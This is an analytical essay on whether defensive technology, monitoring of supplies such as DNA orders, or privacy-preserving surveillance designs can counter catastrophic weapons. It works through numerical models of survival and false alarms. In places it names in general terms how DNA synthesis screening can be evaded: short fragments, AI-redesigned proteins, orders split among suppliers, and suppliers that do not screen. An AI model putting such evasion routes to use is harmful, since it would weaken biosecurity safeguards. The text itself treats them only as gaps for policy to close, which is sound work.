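Maxwell Tabarrok's essay against a global surveillance state proposes protective technology as an alternative. He supposes that every dangerous invention can be paired with another that protects against it, and that no two dangers need to share a protection. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immune systems might counter bioterrorism. He suggests countering easily made nuclear bombs with explosion-resistant buildings, or using the bombs to power vehicles so that people can live far apart. Growing wealth also helps, because richer societies can afford more safety.

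Tabarrok thinks there is almost certainly an invention that would stop a given black ball, because he estimates that at most about one invention in 500 million is a black ball. But a huge number of harmless inventions is weak evidence that one of them stops a particular weapon. For example, a better zip fastener counts as a white ball but would not stop a bomb made from glass and a battery.

Tabarrok argues that if the antidotes do exist, society should want progress to be wide, with many people inventing different things at once. A weapon and its antidote are then more likely to arrive together. Suppose 100 inventions remain, including one weapon and one antidote, and people make them in random order. If the inventions arrive one at a time, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming first. The chance that it comes first or in the same batch as the weapon is about 55 percent if they arrive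 ten at a time, and 75 percent if they arrive fifty at a time. The gain is small unless people make a large share of the remaining inventions at once.

He also wants progress to be fast, because speed shortens the window of vulnerability, the period between the arrival of a weapon and adequate protection against it. If a weapon is due in 10 years and adequate protection in 30, doubling the pace of all research brings them forward to 5 and 15 years, which shortens the window from 20 years to 10.

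### Is faster safer?

A simple model can test this claim. Its numbers are only illustrations. A weapon arrives at a yearly rate λ (lambda), and an antidote at a yearly rate μ (mu). If the antidote comes first, the weapon never does any harm. If the weapon comes first, devastating attacks come at a yearly rate h for as long as only the weapon exists. The chance of survival is

μ/(λ+μ) + [λ/(λ+μ)] × [μ/(μ+h)]

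The first term is the chance that the antidote arrives before the weapon. The second is the chance that the weapon arrives first but the antidote arrives before an attack.

| What changes | λ | μ | h | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 67% |
| All research twice as fast | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 75% |
| All research twice as fast, attacks twice as frequent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
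| All research half as fast | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Only the antidote twice as fast | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Only the weapon half as fast | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 78% |
| Police stop half of all attacks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 75% |

Tabarrok is right if faster research leaves the rate of attacks unchanged. Survival then rises from 67 to 75 percent, the same gain as if the police stopped half of all attacks. But if attacks also become twice as frequent, the gain disappears. Only the ratios between the three rates affect survival, so speeding up all three equally changes only how soon the outcome is decided.

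The argument for speed therefore depends on whether attackers speed up too. They might not if the same few people are willing to attack and the weapon gets no easier to use. They probably would if the research also produced cheaper equipment and better instructions, since more people could then attack and more attempts would succeed. In biology, the second case seems more likely than not, because the tools for making vaccines and pathogens overlap so much.

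The model covers only one weapon. If ten weapons arrived over the centuries, and civilization had an 83 percent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving them all would be about 16 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten, it would need about a 99 percent chance with each. Antidotes would have to arrive much sooner than weapons nearly every time, or the police would have to keep attacks rare until the antidotes arrived.

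### If destruction keeps the advantage

Tabarrok also assumes that technological maturity is safe. Bostrom uses this term for a stage at which productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum possible. If that stage is safe, there must be a defense against every danger by then, and civilization only has to survive until it gets there. But nobody knows whether maturity is safe. Bostrom suggests, for example, that there may never be a technology that protects people from nuclear weapons.

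If no antidote is possible, μ is zero, and the chance of survival is zero however fast research goes. At the starting rates, devastation comes after 30 years on average, with 20 years to invent the weapon and 10 more until somebody uses it. If people invent the weapon twice as fast, the average falls to 20 years. So faster research only brings the catastrophe closer, and civilization can survive only by keeping people from inventing the weapon or using it.

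Suppose there is an even chance that an antidote is possible. Doubling the pace of research, with attacks unchanged, would raise the overall chance of survival from 33 percent to about 38 percent. But if no antidote is possible, people would lose ten years on average.

Safe maturity would not guarantee freedom either. Bostrom counts institutions as technology, and Tabarrok follows him, so the antidote to a weapon might be a surveillance system. The safe final stage might then be a society under unchecked control.

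### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom would rather change the order in which inventions arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which in the model means lowering λ and raising μ. He argues that the order can matter even if people will eventually invent everything. If a weapon arrives late, a defense may already exist, or society may have become better at handling such dangers. His examples of work to speed up include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programs.

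Scientists sometimes defend dangerous research by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom answers that if their work made no difference to the date of a discovery, it would be wasted effort and they should stop for that reason. He adds that even a month's delay could matter. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, shortening the unprotected period by one month lowers the chance of devastation by about 0.8 percentage points. Since devastation at his threshold means about 1.2 billion deaths, the month would save 10 million lives on average. This assumes that the delay does not also postpone the antidote.

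Tabarrok doubts that governments could separate defensive research from offensive research. Work on making vaccines more cheaply may also make pathogens easier to produce, and a government that chooses wrongly could lock in its mistake for a long time. The people who obey a ban may be the least dangerous. If the United Nations banned the use of lasers to enrich uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would probably stop using them to make fuel for power stations, while North Korea might continue.

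In the model, a ban that halves the weapon's rate raises the chance of survival as long as it slows the antidote by less than about 36 percent. A ban that halves both rates lowers the chance of survival from 67 to 60 percent. Regulators therefore need to be right more often than wrong, but they don't need perfect foresight.

A good map of possible technologies would make such bans more precise. Ćirković compares making this map to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about the tens of thousands of parts would find the repair hopeless, but a mechanic has a rough picture of what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. Ćirković thinks researchers could build a similar picture of technology with expert surveys, patent analysis and mathematical methods for weighing uncertain, conflicting criteria.

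Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, and that an invention nobody foresaw probably had few visible links to existing knowledge. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. Ćirković concludes that skeptics have to prove that mapping can't work. But his examples only justify trying to make the map, and a government that wants to ban a line of research needs evidence that the map is accurate.

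A map that marked the black balls would also help anyone who wanted to find one. Nielsen suspects that naming a dangerous technology can almost be enough to bring it about. He writes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people interested in power to start what became the leading AI companies. The map's owners could keep it secret, but secrecy would give them an unusual kind of power and make it harder for outsiders to correct their mistakes.

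Even with a perfect map, someone would still have to fund the defenses. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because much of it is a public good. For example, a railway company that cleans the air in its stations protects many people who never buy a ticket. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, possibly including a "danger tax" on AI, although harm that has not happened yet is hard to price. He says Bostrom and the programmer Vitalik Buterin both see the value of protective technology, but thinks neither has worked out how to make the market favor it.

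### Defensive acceleration

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power. In the title of *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. He connects the offense-defense balance to the supposed choice between catastrophe and unchecked control. When attack is easy, he argues, people live with a constant risk that either a catastrophe will happen or somebody will offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently, whereas they need a protector less if defense is easy.

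This has some historical support. Jervis also observed that rulers tend to concentrate power at home when conquest is easy, for instance by destroying their feudal barons. But the barons' castles were defensive technology too, and peasants did not benefit when a castle kept a bad lord in power. Defenses that protect a country from invasion can also protect its dictator. Buterin recognizes this problem and says he wants defense like that of democratic Switzerland, not that of medieval lords. For this purpose, a vaccine that any modern hospital can make is better than one that a single government controls, even if both work equally well.

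Buterin cites the High-tech Panopticon as an example of extreme central control and objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The first example is weak because the origin of the virus is disputed. The WHO's delay is better evidence, because people who trusted a single authority had less reason to improve the air in their buildings.

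Some AI safety researchers argue that speeding up defenses might work if strong AI were half a century away, but not if it arrives in about three years. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism he received. In the arrival model, if a weapon arrives after 3 years on average and its antidote after 50, with h still at 0.1, the chance of survival is only 21 percent. That would be a strong reason to slow the weapon as well.

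Buterin's first proposal is to make people legally liable for the harm that AI does. He would include the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it in advance. This partly answers Nielsen's complaint about markets, though the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people when the damage would bankrupt everyone involved.

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the signatories could not switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. So even someone who distrusts central control sees a use for some of it when defense may come too late. But this control would be hard to use for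 anything except a general halt.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and software

The balance looks very different for the three kinds of attack that people discuss most.

| | Cost of defense | Speed of deployment | Damage from one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high against many missiles, much lower for guarding scarce material | Years for interceptors or shelters | Up to a city for each bomb |
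| Engineered pathogens | Moderate for clean air and masks, higher for a vaccine against each pathogen | Immediate for filters already installed, months for a new vaccine | From a few deaths to billions |
| Software attacks | Low for each copy of a repair, high for finding every flaw | Hours to send out a repair, much longer to reach every machine | Usually money and services, more if physical equipment fails |

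Nuclear weapons were expensive to invent but are fairly cheap to produce. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen calculates that a later American bomb, the B83, cost about $8,000 per kilotonne of yield, or roughly $10 million per bomb. No shield at a similar price could reliably protect a city. The world's main protection is that weapons material is scarce and hard to make, so governments can guard it without watching the whole population. In the "easy nukes" scenario, that protection would be gone, and nothing as good would replace it.

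Imperfect defenses can stop an epidemic, because it dies out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months because filters in buildings greatly reduce its spread, even though only about 60 percent of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each case would cause three more without filters or precautions, filters halve that to 1.5, and the precautions prevent two thirds of the remaining infections among the 60 percent of people who take them. Each case then causes 0.9 new cases, and the epidemic shrinks. With the same precautions but no filters, each case would cause 1.8 new cases, and the epidemic would grow. If the precautions prevented only half of the remaining infections among those people,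 each case would cause 1.05 new cases even with filters, and the epidemic would grow slowly.

A defense can therefore still succeed when 40 percent of people ignore it, whereas a police force fails completely if it misses one release of the same pathogen. This difference is probably the best reason to expect that protection could replace much of the surveillance that a biological weapon would otherwise seem to require. The defense would still have gaps, since some diseases don't spread through the air, and attackers could release a pathogen in many places or return with a new one. Filters and masks work against many airborne diseases, while each vaccine protects against only a few.

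The air testers in Buterin's story do not exist in the form he describes, and most buildings still lack the filters. He reports more modest progress by early 2025, including work on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that clean indoor air is valuable. The threat may grow before such defenses are in place. Righetti estimates that AI help for amateurs could multiply the risk of a deliberate epidemic several times over if nobody takes countermeasures. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorized about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was remarkably quick but far too slow to stop the first waves.

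Software is easier to defend in one respect, because programmers can copy a patch to millions of machines for almost nothing. When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, people inspecting code by hand still found flaws that automated tools missed. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, which in their model means that both sides are investing more. Whether that favors defenders depends on how many of the same flaws the two sides find and how quickly owners patch their machines. A hospital that can't switch off its equipment to update it may stay exposed long after a patch is available, and publishing the patch can show attackers what to look for.

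Bostrom notes that current cyberattacks are far less destructive than nuclear weapons. Hackers have disabled city services to demand a ransom, but the cities survived. Attacks that damage physical equipment are more dangerous. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli program, did this at an Iranian nuclear facility by using four previously unknown flaws in Windows. Software attacks would become a Type 1 vulnerability only if a small group could do that kind of damage almost everywhere at once. Manual controls and isolated backup systems would make this less likely, even if programmers missed some flaws.

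How far a defense can replace policing depends on the number of attackers. In the earlier example of 10,000 specialists, a defense that made 99 percent of attacks fail would reduce the danger as much as intercepting 99 percent of attempts, without close surveillance of the specialists. Light measures, such as screening orders for dangerous materials, might then be enough to deal with the remaining risk.

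If anyone on earth could attack, and 8,000 people tried each year, the same defense would let 80 attacks through. Society could survive that only if the defense also limited the damage from each successful attack. Clean air might do this by ending an epidemic early. For a bomb made from glass and a battery, nobody knows of a defense that would limit the damage, except for people leaving the cities.

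## What monitoring can catch and how the monitors can be limited

If there is no affordable defense against an attack, someone has to catch the attackers before they strike. According to Bostrom, whether this is feasible depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behavior nobody wants to ban.

The bomb made from glass and a battery does badly on all three tests. Someone could assemble it quickly at home, and the parts would look like a school science project. The pathogen that five people would need a year to make does better on time and visibility, because the team has to find a room, buy equipment and stay in touch for months. It may still fail the third test, since growing a dangerous virus looks much like growing a harmless one, and a camera can't show what is in a flask.

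### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive monitoring with the High-tech Panopticon, named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard could see into every cell. He deliberately gave the parts of his system Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and cars.

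The system's software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that citizens could share the monitoring. A random 100 would see an anonymized recording, and the authorities would receive it only if at least 10 voted to investigate.

The effect of that threshold depends heavily on how often citizens find innocent recordings suspicious. If each citizen has a 5 percent chance of finding an innocent recording suspicious, and they judge independently, about 3 percent of innocent recordings reach the authorities. If the chance is 10 percent, about 55 percent do.

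Bostrom writes that if the yearly cost fell to around $140 a person, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. His claim was true only if GDP was measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP was roughly $135 trillion by that measure, putting the cost at 0.8 percent, but only about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, putting it at 1.2 percent. Growth and inflation have since raised world GDP enough that $140 a person is slightly under 1 percent at market rates and a little over half a percent at purchasing power parity.

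Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which sell for similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power is better for the wages of local officers. A world average also obscures how much more of GDP the system would take in poor countries. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, it would take 14 percent. If anyone can make the weapon, one country without the tags is a serious gap.

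The $140 is a condition rather than an estimate of the system's cost. Even if the equipment were free, $140 would pay for only 14 hours of watching per person per year at $10 an hour. Software would have to do nearly all the monitoring, so the plan depends on how often the software is wrong.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting an attack. The software recognizes 99 percent of them and, over a year, wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It finds 7,920 plotters and misses 80, but it also flags about 8 million innocent people.

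| False-alarm rate per year | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 101 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept jailing up to a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To stay within that ratio, the software needs a false-alarm rate near 0.01 percent, which would still send 800,000 innocent people to jail. He also imagines governments locking up anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack. At exactly 1 percent, that policy would jail 99 innocent people for each plotter, so the two standards are almost the same.

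Because the tags record all day, a rate of 0.01 percent a year would allow the software only one mistake in about 3.65 million days of recording.

But a false alarm doesn't have to end in jail. Spending an hour on each of the 8 million innocent people would take about 4,000 full-time officers, a small police force for the whole world. Suppose these officers clear 99 percent of the innocent people and correctly identify 99 percent of the plotters. That leaves about 80,000 innocent suspects, or roughly ten per plotter. The officers also release about 79 plotters, so the number who escape almost doubles. Every check that protects innocent people is likely to let a few more attackers go. Bostrom mentions a milder version of the jailing policy in a footnote, in which people under weak suspicion would stay free but could not obtain the necessary equipment. A mistake would then do much less harm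 to an innocent person, but this policy helps only if the authorities can control the equipment.

The assumed detection rate of 99 percent is also generous. Hardly anyone has ever tried to destroy a city, so programmers would have few real cases to learn from and have to rely on staged ones. To be 95 percent confident that the software misses no more than one plotter in a hundred, they would need it to catch about 300 staged plots in a row. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than one in 100,000, the rate that would limit the "easy nukes" losses to about one city a decade, they would need it to catch about 300,000 in a row. Real plotters might also behave differently from actors, particularly once they knew what the software looked for.

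### Watching supplies instead of people

Some weapons require a material or machine that few people sell, so a monitor can watch those sales and leave everyone else alone. The three tests show why this works better for some supplies than for others.

| What a monitor watches | Time needed | Visibility | Difference from lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Usually years to build a plant and make enough | High, because the plants are large | Moderate, since the same plants can make reactor fuel |
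| DNA orders | Days or weeks | High if the buyer uses a company, low if the buyer owns a machine | Clear for a known dangerous sequence, less clear for a redesigned one |
| Large computing clusters | Weeks or months for a big AI system | High, because of the electricity they use | Poor without records from inside |
| Glass, metal and batteries | Perhaps hours | Almost none | None |

Watching fewer people reduces the number of innocent suspects but does not by itself improve the ratio of innocent to guilty ones. In the earlier case of 10,000 specialists, each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent still produces about 1,000 innocent suspects for every plotter, but that is only ten innocent people a year, few enough for investigators to look into each case properly.

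Nuclear material is the oldest example. Nielsen retells a conversation in which Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. Guarding the plutonium therefore protects cities even if the design leaks. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons.

Monitoring has a worse record against governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for the nuclear material that countries declare. Iraq ran a secret enrichment program alongside its declared facilities, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1992, inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but nobody stopped the program, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

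In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann partly attribute the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to treaties backed by monitoring. They doubt the same method would work for biological weapons, because satellites can photograph a nuclear plant but a biological weapons laboratory may be one room with a few people in it. They think preventing every biological attack would require about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. That is probably true if the monitor has to watch the laboratories themselves, which is why so much current effort goes into watching what laboratories buy.

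### How well DNA screening works

DNA synthesis turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls it the natural place for a safeguard between designing something dangerous and making it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists showed the danger in 2002 by building poliovirus chemically, and that private organizations had developed voluntary screening software by the mid-2000s.

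*CRC-Screen* (2026) describes how a typical company handles an order for DNA. Software compares the sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, an employee reviews the order, and the company may ask the customer for further assurances. This method is known to be weak against very short pieces of DNA, which give the software too little to compare, and against harmful proteins that AI has redesigned so that they still work but no longer resemble anything on the lists.

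*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested both weaknesses together. Four screening programs, recently patched by their developers against AI redesign, had to recognize redesigned proteins of concern from short pieces of their sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Upgraded versions of the other two also improved. For comparison, the American framework of 2024 initially called for companies to check stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

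This is good evidence that the software can keep up with the redesign methods in the test, though future methods may be harder to detect. It doesn't show how many companies use such software or how carefully they check their customers.

The United States tightened its DNA screening rules on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs and suppliers with simulated attacks. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched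 for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main gap in the screening rules is that they do not cover private buyers. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that do. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the rules to the whole American market, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of this kind.

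*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, collects other experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that somebody could divide a dangerous order among several suppliers, so that none would see enough of it to recognize the danger. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals.

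The geographical gap may be smaller than it looks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without a treaty, foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules.

Even if suppliers met the screening goals that advocates have set for 2030, attackers could still often get through. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and 90 percent of those catch a given dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random is stopped 72 percent of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen is never stopped. Monrad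 and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures that leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

### Where supply points disappear

A supply point is useful only while attackers have to go through it. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so there is no outside company to check the order. The new American policy tries to put the check inside the machine, which must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline work. Gronvall notes that this applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back the many older ones already in laboratories.

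Large computing clusters are easy to find because training the most capable AI systems takes many thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town uses. But a cluster that trains a system to design medicines looks the same from outside as one that trains a system to design weapons. To tell them apart, a monitor would need to know which programs the chips ran, and the owners have commercial reasons to keep that secret. Controlling the supply of chips also becomes less effective once training ends, because the finished system can run on far fewer chips, and anyone who downloads or steals a copy can run it elsewhere. Buterin's proposed chips, which would stop working without a weekly approval, could still limit the use of those copies, but only where they run on such chips.

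Smuggling is another problem. Peterson and colleagues observe that the drug trade moves enormous amounts of money and goods past the police, and that the makers of biological weapons could use the same channels. The comparison probably overstates the danger a little, since a small group of plotters doesn't have millions of customers paying for its smuggling, as drug dealers do. The plotters, however, have to complete only one delivery.

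If the ingredients for a weapon are as common as glass and batteries, monitors would have to watch people instead of materials. The question is whether anyone can build a system that watches people closely and still limits what the monitors can do. For any proposed design, it helps to ask who can change the rules, who acts after an alarm, and what would prevent a secret override.

### Tracing one query

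In *Security without Dystopia*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people do not have to choose between surveillance and danger, because a monitoring system can control the flow of information. Structured transparency combines several such controls, many of which already exist separately. For example, census offices limit the number and type of questions researchers can ask of their data, and banks search anonymized transactions for signs of fraud.

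Drexler outlines a system for detecting domestic threats such as bombs and bioterrorism. With some invented details, a single case might go like this:

1. Suppliers send their sales records to a sealed computer system. Officials cannot browse the records.
2. An AI program inside the system finds that one customer's purchases match a pattern on an approved list. It can follow any clue in the records, but it can report only a case number and the type of threat.
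3. An investigator asks whether the customer works for a registered laboratory. A filter confirms that the question concerns the open case, and the system subtracts it from the agency's yearly allowance. The answer is no.
4. The investigator asks for the customer's name. Five independent offices each hold a key, and three of them have to agree. They read the evidence and approve the request, much as a court approves a subpoena.
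5. The system releases the name and address but nothing else about the customer, and an inspector pays a visit.
6. A year later, auditors open the log and check every step.

The filter would reject a request for the names of everyone at an opposition meeting. The yearly allowance also prevents mass surveillance. If a country of 100 million people allows 10,000 questions a year, the agency can ask about at most one person in 10,000 each year. But the allowance does little to protect the people a would-be dictator most wants to watch, since 10,000 questions would cover a country's senior judges, leading journalists and opposition politicians. Those people have to rely on the filter and the keys.

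The allowance also limits what the system can catch. If the AI program wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the population, investigators would have 100,000 cases and could ask about only a tenth of them. The false-alarm rate would have to be around 0.01 percent to fit the allowance, which is also the rate needed to satisfy the imagined public that accepts a hundred innocent prisoners per plotter.

The number of keys involves a similar compromise. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. With a single keyholder, the risk of an improper approval is 10 percent. Requiring three of five to agree lowers it to about 0.9 percent, and requiring all five lowers it to 0.001 percent. But if each keyholder also has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, requiring all five would fail 41 percent of the time. The three-of-five rule would fail only about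 0.9 percent of the time, so it seems a sensible choice when the police have only hours to act.

This calculation holds only if the keyholders are independent. If one president appoints all five and can dismiss them, five keys may be no safer than one. Drexler says that overseers could withdraw an agency's access after an abuse, but he does not say who would appoint the overseers or who could rewrite the list of approved patterns. He does say that large systems would be complex and offer more ways to fail or be attacked, and that people would need reasons to trust the design and those who run it. He thinks openness about how the system works could create some of that trust, even between hostile states.

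### Surveillance that people could have reason to want

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could increase liberty. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while preserving privacy, most of science, and at least as much freedom as people have now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees. Some would be mathematical proofs, but others would be practical safeguards, because no one can prove mathematically how officials will behave.

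He is encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to have done. Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about the typical citizen, yet serious abuse appears to be rare. This surprises him, and he doesn't claim to fully explain it.

One likely reason is that Apple cannot arrest anyone. It also has competitors, so customers who feel betrayed can buy another phone. A system for stopping weapons would need police to enforce it and could not let anyone opt out. Apple's record is therefore weak evidence about how such a system would behave, although it shows that holding a lot of information does not automatically lead to abuse.

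Nielsen also notes that the designers of most surveillance systems have accepted little outside oversight, seldom divided the work among organizations with different motives, and rarely faced effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means nobody has tried some of the obvious improvements. But he also calls surveillance a more natural monopoly than computing, which would make competition difficult. Several agencies that each collected everything would multiply the danger of a leak or a seizure. Competition would make more sense among the companies that write the detection software, or among auditors rewarded for finding abuse.

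Provably beneficial surveillance is still a research goal. Nielsen does not specify who could change the rules, who would make arrests or how anyone would detect an override, so there is no design to evaluate yet.

### Watching the watchers

The writer David Brin accepts that cameras will spread and wants everyone to have access to them. His book *The Transparent Society* (1998) opens with two future cities that have cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin prefers the second city because officers who know the public is watching have more reason to behave. Peterson and colleagues think this arrangement, known as reciprocal transparency, could hold abuses in check but would destroy privacy.

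The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in a 2008 essay, *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, that equal information does not produce equal power. A police officer who sees your identification can search databases, open a record or put you on a watch list, while seeing the officer's identification gives you no comparable power. More openness on both sides may therefore leave the weaker side worse off.

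Schneier's objection is convincing for two isolated individuals, but less so when a whole city can watch an officer. Video of an illegal arrest can reach a newspaper, a court and the voters, which together have power that the arrested person lacks. Reciprocal transparency therefore works where such institutions already function. A dictator who controls the courts may not care who is watching. Such a ruler could also cut the public's access to the cameras while keeping the government's, and the public would notice but might be unable to do anything about it.

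Dangerous technology adds a problem that Brin's street cameras don't raise. If anyone can look into any laboratory, an attacker can learn from the scientists there, and if the public can follow the police, so can the people they are trying to catch. Closing those cameras to the public would keep this information from attackers and suspects, but it would also let officials hide what they do.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann prefer a network of automatic monitors that keep information even from their operators. People would see the information only after a "tripwire", a condition agreed on by everyone in advance, had been met. The monitors would also watch one another, and the network would act immediately against any that malfunctioned. The three authors are thinking of advanced nanotechnology, which they consider decades away, but they expect such a network to handle biological weapons too.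 Anyone could inspect the design, and all parties would switch the network on at the same time, so that nobody would have to trust a single institution.

This goes further than the other proposals in replacing human enforcement, because the network itself would act after an alarm. Its construction would be decentralized, but the three authors say it would hold an effective monopoly of force, so the power to change its rules is extremely important. If a majority of the parties could rewrite the tripwires, they could turn the network against the minority. If nobody could, any mistake in the original rules would be permanent. People can see what they are agreeing to when the design is open, but openness doesn't show them how to correct it later.

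Building the network could also be dangerous. A country close to finishing its part might attack before its rivals were ready, and fear of this could lead the rivals to strike first. Peterson and colleagues write that they see "no simple answer" to this problem. They also warn that most existing software is too insecure to support such a network, and that after a major breach organizations tend to spend more on familiar methods that don't work.

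### What cryptography cannot settle

Cryptography and mathematical proof can make some of these promises very reliable, but each still depends on something that only people can do.

| Promise | What mathematics can provide | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens a file without permission | Encryption that cannot practically be broken with too few keys | Keep the keyholders independent and make sure that nobody copied the data before encryption |
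| Nobody hides a search | A log in which any later change is detectable | Make sure every search enters the log, read it, and punish abuse |
| The software follows the rules | A proof that the program matches its specification | Write good rules and check that the machines run that program |
| The police arrest only real plotters | Nothing | Investigate carefully, hold fair trials and release the innocent |

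Even the strongest proofs of software security rest on assumptions about the physical world. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, an operating system core that has a mathematical proof of its security and also withstood a deliberate attack by experts. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, so anyone who can alter the chip can defeat the software without finding an error in the proof.

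Cameras create a similar weakness. Bostrom notes that the authorities in the High-tech Panopticon would not need to break codes, because they could see everything people typed and read. The Panopticon's own recordings are also exposed until the tag encrypts them, so whoever makes the tags could design them to keep a hidden, unencrypted copy. To rule that out, independent inspectors would have to choose tags at random, take them apart and be free to publish what they found.

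The American government has already given up safeguards of this kind once. William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, started a monitoring system called ThinThread that filtered information and automatically encrypted data about individuals. Investigators could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime. According to Peterson and colleagues, the program was canceled shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it.

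A legislature could make such a replacement harder by giving the keys to offices that the agency cannot dismiss or defund, and by making the data unreadable unless those offices renew their consent every year. This would stop officials from quietly removing the safeguards, but a government could still secretly build another system if nobody could inspect its budget and buildings.

How much it matters if officials override a monitoring system's safeguards depends on what the system collects. Officials who defeated every safeguard on DNA screening would learn who had ordered which sequences. If they did the same to the Panopticon, they would have recordings of nearly every conversation in the country, including those of the people trying to stop them.

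## State and society restraining each other

When officials override the safeguards on a monitoring system, somebody outside the government has to be strong enough to stop them. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson try to explain how a society can keep that strength while its government also grows more powerful. They plot countries on a graph, with the power of society on one axis and the power of the state on the other, and argue that liberty lasts only in a corridor between the axes, where each side can restrain the other.

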